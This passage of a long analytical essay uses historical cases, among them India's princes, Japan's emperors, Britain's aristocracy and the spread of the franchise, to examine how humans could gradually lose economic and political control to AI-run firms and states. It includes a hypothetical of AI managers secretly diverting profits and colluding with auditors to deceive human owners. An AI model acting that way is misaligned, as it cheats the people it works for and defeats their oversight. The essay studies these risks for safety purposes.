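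The princes gave up their territory, their revenues and their armies. Their payments reportedly totaled about 58 million rupees a year at first, but had fallen to about 48 million (\$6.4 million) by 1970, mainly because the government paid many heirs less than their fathers. About 278 princes shared the total. The maharaja of Mysore got 2.6 million rupees a year, and the ruler of Katodia got 192 rupees, or about \$26. The sums were fixed and prices roughly doubled over the two decades to 1970, so the total lost more than half its real value before the payments were abolished. By then they made up only about 0.1% of the central government's spending.

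Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to end the payments anyway. Her party considered them indefensible in a poor democracy, and several princes had campaigned for its opponents. In September 1970 a constitutional amendment to abolish the payments passed the lower house of parliament but fell one vote short of the required two-thirds in the upper house, where 149 of the 224 members voting supported it.

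The next day President V. V. Giri, acting on the government's advice, withdrew recognition from every prince. The constitution promised payments only to recognized rulers, so this would have ended the payments without an amendment. The princes sued. On December 15, 1970, the Supreme Court ruled nine to two that the president's power to recognize rulers did not allow him to abolish them as a class, and that the princes were still entitled to their payments.

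The government changed the constitution rather than defy the Court. Gandhi called an early election, and in March 1971 her party won 352 of the 518 seats in the lower house. Parliament then passed the 26th Amendment, which took effect on December 28, 1971. It removed the guarantee from the constitution and ended the payments and the official recognition of the princes, without compensation. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in 1993.

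The constitutional guarantee and the Court's ruling delayed the end by about 15 months. In all, the princes received somewhat more than a billion rupees for their states.

Modern defenders of Austin argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a large and lasting majority of American voters could overcome any legal limit by electing politicians who would amend the Constitution and appoint friendly judges. Gandhi's majority did roughly that. In 1973 her government also appointed A. N. Ray as chief justice. He was one of the two judges who had voted against the princes, and the government passed over three more senior judges who had all voted for them.

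The princes' bargain is perhaps the closest historical match to one that people might make with AI-run firms, or with governments that depend on those firms, giving up control in exchange for a guaranteed income. The princes had leverage in 1947 because a ruler who refused to join India could cause a great deal of trouble. By 1970 they had handed over everything the government wanted. A two-thirds rule protected them only until their opponents won enough seats. The samurai had also exchanged military power for an income that the government later cut, though they at least received bonds.

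The amendment let the princes keep their other property, such as palaces, jewels and shares, under the same laws as other rich Indians. Some turned their palaces into hotels. They could also still run for office. Madhavrao Scindia, who gave the 1970 case its name, entered parliament in 1971 and later became railways minister under Gandhi's son. His seat, which he held on the same terms as any other citizen, proved worth more to him than the clause that had given princes special treatment.

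### Japan's emperors keep the title

Japan's emperors lost their power to military rulers who mostly found it convenient to leave them in office. From 1192 to 1868, the most powerful man in the country was usually a shogun or someone acting in a shogun's name. The emperor formally appointed the shogun but could rarely refuse.

The retired emperor Go-Toba tried to overthrow the shogunate in 1221, but its army defeated his within weeks. The shogunate exiled him and two other former emperors, then put another member of the imperial family on the throne. Emperor Go-Kashiwabara, who succeeded his father in 1500, waited 21 years for his enthronement ceremony because the court couldn't pay for it. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, treated the court more generously but regulated it closely. In 1615 they issued rules requiring the emperor to put learning first. By the 18th century they allowed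 the court land yielding about 30,000 *koku* of rice a year, compared with about 4 million from the shogun's own lands. One *koku* was roughly enough to feed a person for a year.

The imperial title survived because it gave the shoguns what Hume called opinion, people's belief that they had a right to rule, and supporting one poor family in Kyoto was a cheap way to get it. The shoguns' enemies could use the title too. The samurai who overthrew the last shogun in 1868 acted in the name of a 15-year-old emperor, and for years afterward they made most of the decisions themselves.

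The Japanese throne is an extreme case of an institution that survived while losing its power. Someone who predicted in 1192 that it would last would have been right for more than eight centuries, but would have learned almost nothing about who would govern Japan. Human shareholders' meetings could last in the same way if AI-run firms used a human vote to show one another that their managers were legitimate. That is only mildly comforting, because the shoguns needed just one imperial family, and firms that wanted human approval as a formality might need a few thousand compliant shareholders, not billions of people with enough to live on.

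### Three different failures for the factory town

The town whose residents want filters on the factory's chimneys could lose in any of these ways, and the right protection depends on which one it faces.

| | Cherokee Nation | India's princes | Japan's emperors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Won in the Supreme Court in 1832 | Won in the Supreme Court in 1970 | Formal power to appoint the shogun |
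| What the stronger side did | Ignored the ruling | Obeyed it, then amended the constitution | Kept the office and made the decisions |
| The same loss for the town | The factory ignores a court order to stop, and the AI bailiffs don't come | The factory obeys, and the legislature then raises the emissions limit | The residents win every vote, and the smoke stays the same |

If the factory ignores the court, the town needs enforcers who will obey a judge over both the factory and the government. Better training of the AI bailiffs could help with that, but it wouldn't help a town in the princes' position, which needs votes in the legislature, or at least allies there who want clean air for their own reasons. A constitutional right to clean air would give the town time, and the princes' 15 months suggest it should use that time to find those allies.

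These failures can also follow one another. Georgia ignored the Supreme Court for years, and then the Treaty of New Echota gave the federal government a legal basis for removing the Cherokee. A factory might likewise defy a court order until a friendlier legislature legalized its pollution.

If the town were in the position of Japan's emperors, it might not notice that it had lost its power. The emperors' power had been passing to regents and retired emperors long before the first shogun, so its end has no single date, unlike a refused court order or a new statute. The residents could find out by occasionally voting for something the factory's managers clearly didn't want, such as a week's shutdown, and then measuring the air with their own instruments.

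## Britain's landed aristocracy: losing ground without being robbed

The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up nearly two-thirds of Britain's wealth around 1700. The aristocracy and gentry owned most of that farmland and controlled Parliament. Farmland now makes up less than 2% of the country's wealth, though no British government ever confiscated the great estates.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge draws on this history to explain why he doubts that people could stay in charge of an automated economy just by owning it. British landowners entered the industrial revolution with nearly all the capital. Factories and railways needed a lot of it, so the landowners were in a perfect position to buy the new economy as it grew, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players. Millidge thinks humans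 could lose their position in the same way, even if they started out owning everything and nobody broke the law.

### How newcomers overtake the owners of everything

Millidge argues that the aristocracy lost ground partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Land gave a fairly predictable return, while a cotton mill could fail or earn far more, and the people who understood mills were the first to invest in them. Richard Arkwright, a former barber, built some of the earliest mills and died in 1792 worth about half a million pounds. Computing power, AI systems and things nobody has thought of yet could similarly become the most valuable capital, and the owners of today's companies may be slow to move their money into them.

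Owners also can't capture all the value that others create with their property. Suppose a landowner rents a riverside field to a farmer for £50 a year. A mill owner would pay up to £500 for the water power, but the landowner doesn't know the cotton business and settles for £100. The mill owner keeps the other £400 and invests it. Farm tenants rarely got such a bargain, because landlords could predict harvests well enough to charge nearly everything a tenant could pay. Millidge expects AI systems to build up savings as the mill owner did, because they will know better than their human investors how much they can earn with capital.

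These savings then earn returns of their own. Millidge argues that even if the original owners lose only 1% of the value to newcomers in each round of growth, their share of the economy shrinks geometrically, and he suspects the real figure is more than half.

How fast the human share of wealth shrinks depends on growth as well as on the size of the leak. If all wealth earns a return $g$ a year and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the return on human wealth ends up with AI systems, the human share shrinks at a rate of about $\varepsilon g$ a year. With a return of 10% and a leak of 1%, it takes almost 700 years to halve. With a leak of 50%, it takes 14 years. A 1% leak would matter within a lifetime only if the economy grew explosively, which is roughly what Millidge has in mind.

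### What happened to the landowners

Landowners fell behind more slowly than Millidge's account might suggest. An official survey in the 1870s found that fewer than 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the British Isles. According to the historian W. D. Rubinstein, landowners made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880, a century after Arkwright's first mills.

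Some aristocrats understood the new economy well. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester. His nephew, who inherited the profits and later became the first Duke of Sutherland, invested £100,000 in the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. But even these dukes owned only a small share of the new economy, and most of the rest belonged to people whose grandparents had owned little.

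From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain. The price of wheat fell from about 57 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in 1877 to 23 shillings in 1894, and some landowners lost half their farm income. Historians have usually dated the aristocracy's economic decline from this slump.

Matthew Bond and Julien Morton (2024) dispute that decline in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*. They searched for the probate records, the official valuations of what people leave when they die, of every hereditary peer who died in those 160 years, and found about 3,000 out of 4,000. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value between the late 19th and early 20th centuries, but the peers' average fortune rose in real terms. Mark Rothery likewise found no significant fall among 250 families of the landed gentry between 1870 and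 1935. However, Bond and Morton left out land held in family settlements, which an heir could use but not freely sell, and the great estates consisted largely of such land. Their evidence therefore shows that peers' personal fortunes survived the slump, but not that their estates did.

Taxes did more visible damage. Parliament introduced a new estate duty in 1894, with a top rate of 8%. It doubled the top rate from 20% to 40% in 1919 and raised it further, to 80% after the Second World War. Bond and Morton estimate that peers who inherited just after the 1919 increase took effect had fortunes nearly £10 million smaller on average, in 2018 prices, than peers who inherited just before. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* puts peers' average wealth, in today's money, at over £20 million in the early 20th century and about £5 million after the Second World War.

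*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier article by the same two researchers, dates the serious decline to the Second World War instead. The two dates are fairly easy to reconcile, because a peer who inherited in 1922 might well have died in the 1940s. Newly ennobled businessmen, who were much richer than the old landed peers, also raised the average between the wars, which hid the decline. Some of the recorded decline may not be real, since peers had good reason to move money into trusts and give it away before they died. The article cites an estimate by the economist Neil Cummins that hidden wealth explains 20% to 32% of the recorded fall in the fortunes of the richest Britons up to 1992.

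Millidge's explanation, that landowners lost out because they didn't understand modern capital, doesn't fit the 20th-century figures very well. If it were right, industrialists should have pulled further ahead, but business peers lost their lead over landed ones, and the wealth of peers as a group rose and fell with that of other rich Britons. The richest 1% owned about 70% of the country's wealth at the start of the century and less than 20% by the early 1980s. Dilution explains much of landowners' decline before 1914. After that, heavy taxes and two wars reduced nearly all large fortunes, whatever they consisted of.

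The land sales after the First World War were often good business for the landowners, though they look like a defeat. Historians have long said that about a quarter of England changed hands between 1917 and 1921, though some later estimates are much lower. Many of the buyers were tenants, and the share of farmland that farmers owned themselves rose from about 11% in 1914 to 36% in 1927. Land yielded around 3% a year at the time and securities 7% or 8%, so a landowner who sold a £100,000 estate and bought bonds could raise his income from £3,000 a year to over £7,000. Some heirs had to sell to pay death duties, but nobody seized their land. Landowners who could afford to wait did better still in the end, because farmland prices rose at least sixfold in real terms between the 1930s and the 1970s.

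### The Lords lose their veto

Until 1911 the House of Lords, where most members had inherited their seats, could reject any bill, which gave landowners a defense against taxes. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that raised death duties and taxed increases in the value of land. The Liberal government fought two elections over this and won both narrowly. The Parliament Act 1911 then took away the Lords' power to block tax and spending bills and let them delay most others for only two years. A second act in 1949 cut the delay to one year.

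The Lords passed the 1911 Parliament Act themselves, by 131 votes to 114. The king had agreed to create hundreds of new Liberal peers if they refused, so refusing would have lost them their majority in the chamber without stopping the act. Legislators able to create AI voters could make the same kind of threat to human voters.

Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power. Britain's peers lost their power in a different order. Land's share of national wealth shrank first, while the peers were still getting richer. Then they lost their veto, and taxes cut deeply into their fortunes only after that. The decline in land's share may have left them too weak to resist taxation, but the widening of the vote weakened them too, and a single country's history can't separate the two causes.

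Most of the 750 hereditary peers lost their seats in the House of Lords in 1999. Tony Blair's government let 92 stay, supposedly for a short time, to avoid a rebellion in the Lords. They remained for 26 years, until the UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* removed them on April 29, 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Lords a-leaving* (2026) reports that the Lords dropped their opposition in return for a promise to let some of the 92 come back as life peers, whose children can't inherit their seats. In May the government announced 26 such peerages.

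The 2026 act took away hereditary peers' seats in Parliament but left their titles, land and houses alone. One of the 92 peers, Charles Courtenay, the 19th Earl of Devon, still has his family's castle, according to KIOS's *End of an heir-a* (2026). The castle survived two sieges, in the 15th and 17th centuries.

### What the survivors kept

The remaining aristocrats are far from poor. In every decade Bond and Morton studied, the median peer left more than £1 million in 2018 prices. Since the 1980s, peers' average fortunes have returned to Victorian levels in real terms, although not relative to the much larger economy. Chris Bryant's *Entitled* (2017) cites a 2010 report for *Country Life* magazine that the aristocracy still owned a third of Britain's land, though the figure is rough because the land records were incomplete. A Spectator Australia review of Eleanor Doughty's history of the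 aristocracy reports that the Duke of Sutherland's estate has shrunk by 94%, from 1.4 million acres to 81,367, which is still more than 120 square miles.

These survivors make the aristocracy's record look better than it was. A title and most of the estate usually went to one son, so the figures for peers leave out his brothers and sisters, who got much less. Courtenay, for example, has three older sisters. Other families died out or sold their estates. We can therefore learn little from an average for peers about how all the descendants of the landowners of 1800 have fared. Those descendants would be the better comparison for billions of people hoping to live on their shares.

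Some families survived by marrying their titles to new money. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American railway heiress, and received \$2.5 million in railway stock. He acquired the new kind of capital without having to understand railways. Human owners probably won't have this option with AI-run firms, which would have little reason to want a marriage into a human family.

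### Who would own the AI entrepreneurs?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect automation to favor the people who already own capital. Capital and labor have so far needed each other. A third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate more hammers, each hammer earns less and the workers who use them earn more. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%. Once robots can swing the hammers, extra capital stays useful and its owners' share of income approaches 100%.

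Trammell and Patel mostly worry about inequality among people. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and the richest 1% hold 54% of American households' shares in listed companies. The rich also save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the most patient savers among the heirs of those who were richest when automation arrived. The same reasoning, applied to Britain in 1760, would have favored the landowners.

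Trammell and Patel acknowledge that new firms have diluted old fortunes, because founders and early employees keep much of what they create. They expect this to stop once "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down." If Richard Arkwright had been an AI owned by a duke, for example, the duke would have collected the profits from his cotton mills.

The main disagreement with Millidge is over whether AI systems will own what they earn, as the newcomers in Millidge's account do. If every AI system works loyally for a human owner, value passes from one human to another, and humans as a group still own everything. If AI systems can keep part of what they make, that part leaves human ownership permanently.

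It is not clear that humans will keep the capital. In a comment under the essay, a contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Millidge and predicts that the human share will fall to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel do not really argue against this. They discuss family trusts and charitable foundations as future owners, but not AI systems. They also expect foundations that spend slowly to hold a growing share of wealth, and a foundation has trustees instead of owners. If AI trustees ran such a foundation for a purpose that no living person could change, its capital would be outside human control even though no AI owned any of it.

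The law could also let AI systems own property outright, as Assadi recommends. But the wages and savings meant to give them a stake in the law would dilute human wealth. His remedy therefore lowers the risk of robbery but raises the risk that humans end up with a small share of the economy. Millidge would rather stop anyone from building AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human control. He sees little profit in building fully independent systems but worries that competition will push firms to gradually give their AI systems more autonomy.

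### Buying the whole market

A human shareholder doesn't have to guess which new industry will succeed. An index fund buys a small piece of every company on a list, and the owner's wealth grows as those companies do. If the Duke of Bridgewater's heirs had held a thousandth of every British business, including each new one from the day it opened, they would have gained from every industry that grew.

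But nobody could have sold them such a fund. They could buy railway shares in the 1830s, but most cotton mills were family partnerships. Today's index funds miss many new firms too. Trammell and Patel report that private companies, whose shares ordinary investors can't buy on a stock exchange, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Firms often grow fastest before they are listed. Millidge adds that a very profitable young firm may hardly need outside money, and then no investor can buy much of it at any price.

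Index investors get some of this growth indirectly, for example through Microsoft, a listed company that owns part of OpenAI. AI could also make private firms easier to value and small savings easier to pool. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing private firms more heavily than public ones to encourage them to list. How much of this growth an index fund would miss may therefore depend largely on the tax code.

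Owners also have to make sure managers pass on the profits. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, because the owner (the principal) relies on an agent who knows more and may want something else. In the 1840s George Hudson, known as the Railway King, ran companies that controlled a large part of Britain's railways. He paid dividends out of capital, so the companies looked more profitable than they were, and sold shares to one of his own companies above the market price. Shareholders set up committees to examine the books, and his empire collapsed in 1849.

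Hudson's shareholders could follow the accounts once they looked, but people who owned AI-run firms might not be able to. Millidge argues that the managers would be smarter and faster than their investors, and that investors who hold a little of everything have almost no reason to study any one firm. A manager could sell parts cheaply to a company it secretly favored or overpay for computing power, and the lost profits might look like bad luck. Human owners would need AI auditors at least as capable as the managers, with no reason to collude with them. Owners with such auditors might well be cheated less than Hudson's shareholders were, but Millidge thinks that without good auditors, humans could lose practical control of the economy long before they lost legal ownership of most of it.

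Owners can also lose ground when firms issue new shares. Suppose a firm pays its AI managers each year in new shares equal to 2% of the existing ones. After 35 years, the original owners hold half of the company without having sold any shares. If the firm instead sells the new shares at a fair price, the original owners lose no money, because they own a smaller part of a richer company. But their share of the economy falls unless they buy some of the new shares.

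Something like this has happened throughout the history of stock markets. The investment writers William Bernstein and Robert Arnott estimated that dividends per share grew about two percentage points a year more slowly than the economy over the 20th century, because new companies produced much of the growth. Shareholders could more than make up for this by reinvesting their dividends, but rentiers live on theirs and can reinvest only what they don't spend.

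Humans' share of wealth could therefore shrink even with a perfect index fund and honest managers. Suppose all capital earns 8% a year after running costs, and AI systems reinvest everything while humans spend 5% of their wealth each year on food, houses and holidays. Human wealth then grows at 3% and AI wealth at 8%. Trammell and Patel predict a similar outcome among people, with the most patient savers ending up with nearly everything. AI systems could be very patient savers if they didn't need to spend on themselves.

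The gap doesn't have to be that wide. If returns were very high, a rich person could live well on a tiny fraction of her wealth and reinvest nearly all the rest. But someone with modest savings couldn't, and people with no savings would have nothing to reinvest.

### Six percent after a century

Suppose that humans start with 90% of all wealth, AI systems own the other 10%, and human wealth grows five percentage points a year more slowly. If growth compounds continuously, the human share after $t$ years is

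$$s(t)=\frac{0.9\,e^{-0.05t}}{0.9\,e^{-0.05t}+0.1}.$$

In the table, human wealth grows at 3% and AI wealth at 8%, though any two rates five points apart would give the same human share. The last column shows how much land humans could afford compared with the start, if the amount of land is fixed and everyone always spends the same fraction of their wealth on it.

| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth (start = 1) | Land humans can afford |
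|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 77% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 40 | 55% | 3.3 | 61% |
| 60 | 31% | 6 | 34% |
| 80 | 14% | 11 | 16% |
| 100 | 6% | 20 | 6% |

Humans lose majority ownership after about 44 years. The decline is easy to overlook at first because AI systems own so little that even rapid growth in their holdings barely changes the total. Twenty years after retiring in year 0, a person would find that humans still owned three-quarters of everything and that her own savings had grown by 80%.

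The outcome depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. If human wealth grew one percentage point more slowly, humans would still own 77% after a century. If it grew ten points more slowly, they would lose their majority in 22 years. Nobody knows what the gap would be, or whether there would be one, so the table shows how dilution works and doesn't predict when it will happen.

### Twenty times richer and short of land

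After 100 years, the humans in the table own a small minority of the economy but are 20 times richer than when they started. Millidge accepts that nearly everyone might live in great abundance while the human share sinks toward zero. This could be a very good outcome for someone who cares more about comfort than control. The Earl of Devon, for example, probably doesn't mind that technology companies are worth more than his castle.

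Whether people with 20 times as much money can live comfortably depends on prices. In the table, total spending on land rises 316-fold while the amount of land stays the same, so land becomes 316 times as expensive. People who are 20 times richer can then afford only about a sixteenth as much land as before. They would have plenty of whatever robots can make in unlimited quantities, but too little of anything robots can't make that AI-run firms also want.

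Britain's aristocrats ran into a mild version of this with servants. The historian M. L. Bush thinks heavy taxes and a shortage of servants ended the traditional aristocratic way of life around the Second World War. Factories and offices had been offering housemaids better jobs, so a family whose real income had stayed the same could no longer afford the household its grandparents had run. The aristocrats could do their own cooking, but if AI-run firms outbid people for farmland and fuel, those people would have no such substitute.

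Energy differs from land because producers can supply more of it. Using the table's numbers, and assuming everyone also spends a constant fraction of wealth on energy, supply would have to grow by about 2.8% a year for humans to be able to buy as much after a century as at the start. If it grew by 4% a year, they could buy three and a half times as much. Food is in between, since it needs land and sunlight, but greenhouses and cheap power can replace some of both.

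Trammell and Patel think that severe shortages are probably a long way off. The owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income today, and that share shows few signs of rising. Land far from cities is still cheap. The price of a median American house, about \$411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to approach 100% eventually if firms fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. By then, people who had kept only company shares might have done better to buy land.

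Owning land would protect people from its rising price better than any index fund, because they wouldn't have to bid for what they already had. British landowners who kept their estates through the bad decades benefited in this way. A family that owned its home and some farmland could keep both without outbidding anyone, as long as it could pay its taxes. But it might not be able to pay them for long if they were based on what an AI-run firm would pay for the site.

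## Votes where the state can do without its citizens

A family that lives on income from its land or shares can lose them if the legislature sets taxes the family can't pay. Today the family can help vote the legislators out. How well that threat would protect the family in an automated economy depends on why governments respond to voters.

Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states have served their citizens mainly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States built schools when they needed skilled workers, and the need for willing soldiers gave them a reason to extend political rights. AI could remove these needs one by one, with taxes on AI-run firms replacing taxes on wages. They expect competition between countries to speed this up, because a state that insisted on human soldiers and officials might fall behind its rivals.

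Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a state that can do without its citizens to one funded by oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals often treat their citizens worse than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue in their core essay that powerful organizations look after people because people bring in money or can threaten the leaders' hold on power. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Oil eventually runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia some reason to prepare its people for other work, but a government funded by AI would have no such reason.

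Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, notes that states have existed for about 5,000 years but democracy has been common only for the last 200. He thinks industry helped it spread by making elites less afraid that voters would take their wealth and more afraid of unrest. Voters can divide up a landlord's fields fairly easily, but a car factory is worth little in pieces, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industry also gathered workers in cities, where they could strike and riot. Automation would end the strikes and might end the riots. It would also make the rich more afraid of voters again, since seizing the wealth of people who don't work would disrupt very little. Garfinkel gave about a four in five chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years, though he has since played the number down. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic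 Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AI as a tail risk, unlikely but very bad.

### Fear of revolution

In the 19th century, the rich men who controlled Europe's parliaments repeatedly gave the vote to poorer men, which puzzles economists because the new voters could be expected to tax the rich. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich feared revolution. They could have handed out money instead, but the poor would have expected the money to stop once the danger had passed. With the vote, the poor could make sure that it continued.

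Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a poor family earns 10 a year, and the most that taxes on the rich can add is 5. A revolution would leave the family with 13 a year for good, because it would destroy much of what it seized. The family values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so a permanent income is worth ten times the yearly amount. With the vote, the family gets 15 every year, worth 150. Revolution is worth 130. Now suppose the elite keep power and pay only in years when a revolution could succeed, and that each later year has a probability $q$ of being one. From such a year onward, the family can expect

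$$15 + 9\,(10 + 5q) = 105 + 45q.$$

This exceeds 130 only if $q$ is above about 56%. If dangerous years are rarer than that, handouts can't prevent a revolution, and the elite have to concede the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson draw the odd conclusion that well-organized workers may be less likely to get the vote. They think this explains why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state long before it got full democracy.

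If machines could defeat any revolt, there would be no dangerous years, and the elite would not have to grant votes or handouts. The family would have only the 10 it earns, and in an economy without human labor it would not earn that either.

Acemoglu and Robinson support their theory with the histories of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Riots preceded the British reforms of 1832 and 1867. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution." His reform was modest, leaving an electorate of 813,000 in a population of about 24 million.

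A few well-chosen histories can support many theories, so Aidt and Jensen ran a broader test in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014). Nobody can directly measure how frightened a government was, so they used revolutions in other countries, which could alarm a government without being the result of its own politics. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king watched revolution spread across central Europe and promised reform to a crowd outside his palace.

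For their main estimates, Aidt and Jensen counted 16 major revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938. They compared these with the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries, and with the dates of reforms in a larger sample. One more revolution abroad went with a rise in the share of men with the vote of about two percentage points immediately and about 30 in the long run. It also raised the odds of a reform by 75%. The result held when they allowed for income, schooling, urbanization, war and the number of prominent liberal writers in each country. Unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to account for the result. This is good evidence that fear of revolution mattered, though revolutions may also have spread ideas.

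Their model also lets the elite choose repression. The elite share power only if crushing a revolt would cost them more than all their present and future losses from democracy. If democracy costs them 2 a year, those losses are worth 20 today at the same discount rate as before. The elite would then grant the vote if repression cost 30, but not if machine police and better surveillance cut that cost to 5.

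### Soldiers, women and sewers

Other researchers stress the need for soldiers. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, argue that a conscript army fights well only if the conscripts have something to gain from winning. An elite whose promises nobody trusts may have to offer the conscripts the vote. Britain's 1918 reform fits this argument rather well. It gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from age 19, and took it away from most conscientious objectors for five years.

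But soldiers have often waited a long time for the vote. Japan began to draft commoners in 1873 and gave all adult men the vote only in 1925. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War, but after it few Indians could vote, and the assemblies they elected had limited powers. Aidt and Jensen accounted for war in their estimates and found only some evidence that it led to voting reform.

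States have also needed fewer soldiers for decades. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the 19th century, while accurate long-range weapons made them less useful in the late 20th. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and the men it no longer needed to draft kept the vote. This is some evidence that voting rights can outlast one of their original causes, although the government still needed those men's work and taxes.

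Fear of revolution doesn't explain well how women, who are half of today's voters, got the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that British women won it, in 1918 and 1928, mostly because attitudes had changed. Suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they never came close to overthrowing the government. Extending the vote to women also didn't threaten the rich much, because women as a group were no poorer than the men they lived with. Women's suffrage is therefore the best historical support for the hope that a group without military power can gain and keep political rights. But women had fathers, husbands and sons who could already vote, and the economy needed their work. Humans would have neither advantage in an economy and a state run by AI.

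Sometimes the rich may have benefited from a larger electorate. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that having few voters encourages politicians to buy votes with favors. Suppose a politician has £1,000 to spend and a sewer would be worth £30 to each voter. He can win over ten voters by giving them £100 each, but a hundred voters would get only £10 each, so he builds the sewer instead. A majority of the elite might prefer sewers to competing for favors, and so vote for a wider franchise without being threatened by anyone. Lizzeri and Persico think the growth of public spending in 19th-century Britain fits this account. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* groups their theory with others in which elites share power to get something built that they can't finance alone.

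This sounds more hopeful for people with no force of their own, but it depends on the elite and the poor needing the same things. Rich Victorians wanted sewers partly because cholera spread from the slums to their own streets, a risk that machines don't face. AI-run firms might well want good roads and honest courts, and human voters could help them get these, but AI voters could help just as well.

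In *Democracy by Mistake*, Daniel Treisman (2020) examined democratizations since 1800 and found that theories of deliberate choice could explain at most a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to keep power and blundered. They called elections they expected to win, started wars and lost them, or began small reforms that got out of hand. If so, capable AI advisers would make dictatorships less likely to become democracies, because their rulers would make fewer such mistakes.

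People who already live in democracies have more reason to be hopeful. In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), Treisman estimates an extremely low risk of democratic breakdown in the United States, far lower than in any democracy that has failed. Evidence from 1920 to 2019 in *Why Democracies Survive* suggests that high economic development protects democracies. An automated economy could be much richer than today's, but nearly all rich democracies became rich through their citizens' work, so their record can't show whether wealth alone keeps elections going.

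### Votes that people lost

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that once the elite have extended the vote, they can't take it back. They argue that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. But their own account of France includes an exception. The revolution of 1848 gave all adult men the vote, but by 1850 the threat of revolution had receded and parliament disenfranchised 2.8 million of them. Louis Napoleon seized power the next year and restored their vote, but he used local officials to promote the government's candidates so heavily that elections decided very little for years.

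The American South is a more troubling example. After the Civil War, Congress gave Black men there the vote, and federal troops protected it until 1877. Violence and fraud then kept many Black men from the polls, and between 1890 and 1908 the Southern states excluded most of the rest by law, using literacy tests and taxes that people had to pay before voting. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,300 in 1900. The constitutional amendment that banned racial discrimination in voting remained law throughout, but it became effective across the South only after 1965, when the federal government began sending its own officials to register voters.

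This supports the view that rights depend on enforcement, but it fits less well with the idea that states heed the people whose work they need. Southern landowners depended on Black farm workers and passed laws to stop them from leaving, yet still took away their vote. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to work or go elsewhere, and Southern employers and sheriffs did their best to prevent both.

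### Oil in place of taxes

Oil states offer a more direct test of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' money. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income, religion and location in the Middle East. A country as dependent as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. Ross found some support for the explanation that oil lets governments keep taxes low and spend freely, so people have less reason to demand a say, and signs that oil pays for larger security forces.

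Comparing countries with one another can be misleading. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when geologists found oil there in 1938, so oil can't have created the monarchy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data that went back as far as 1800. They found no sign that countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, or that they fell behind similar countries without these resources in democracy. In some tests, the countries with more resources became more democratic.

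Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change*. Before the 1970s, foreign companies ran most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalized the companies as the price of oil soared. Andersen and Ross split Haber and Menaldo's data into the periods before and after this change. They found that oil had little effect in the earlier period, but that in the later one, dictatorships with more oil were less likely to become democracies.

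Splitting the data after seeing the first results makes a finding less reliable, but this split has a good reason: oil can free a government from relying on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. The evidence best supports the fairly narrow conclusion that large oil revenues help dictators stay in power. The evidence that they destroy working democracies is much weaker. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not.

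### Norway, Kuwait and Oman

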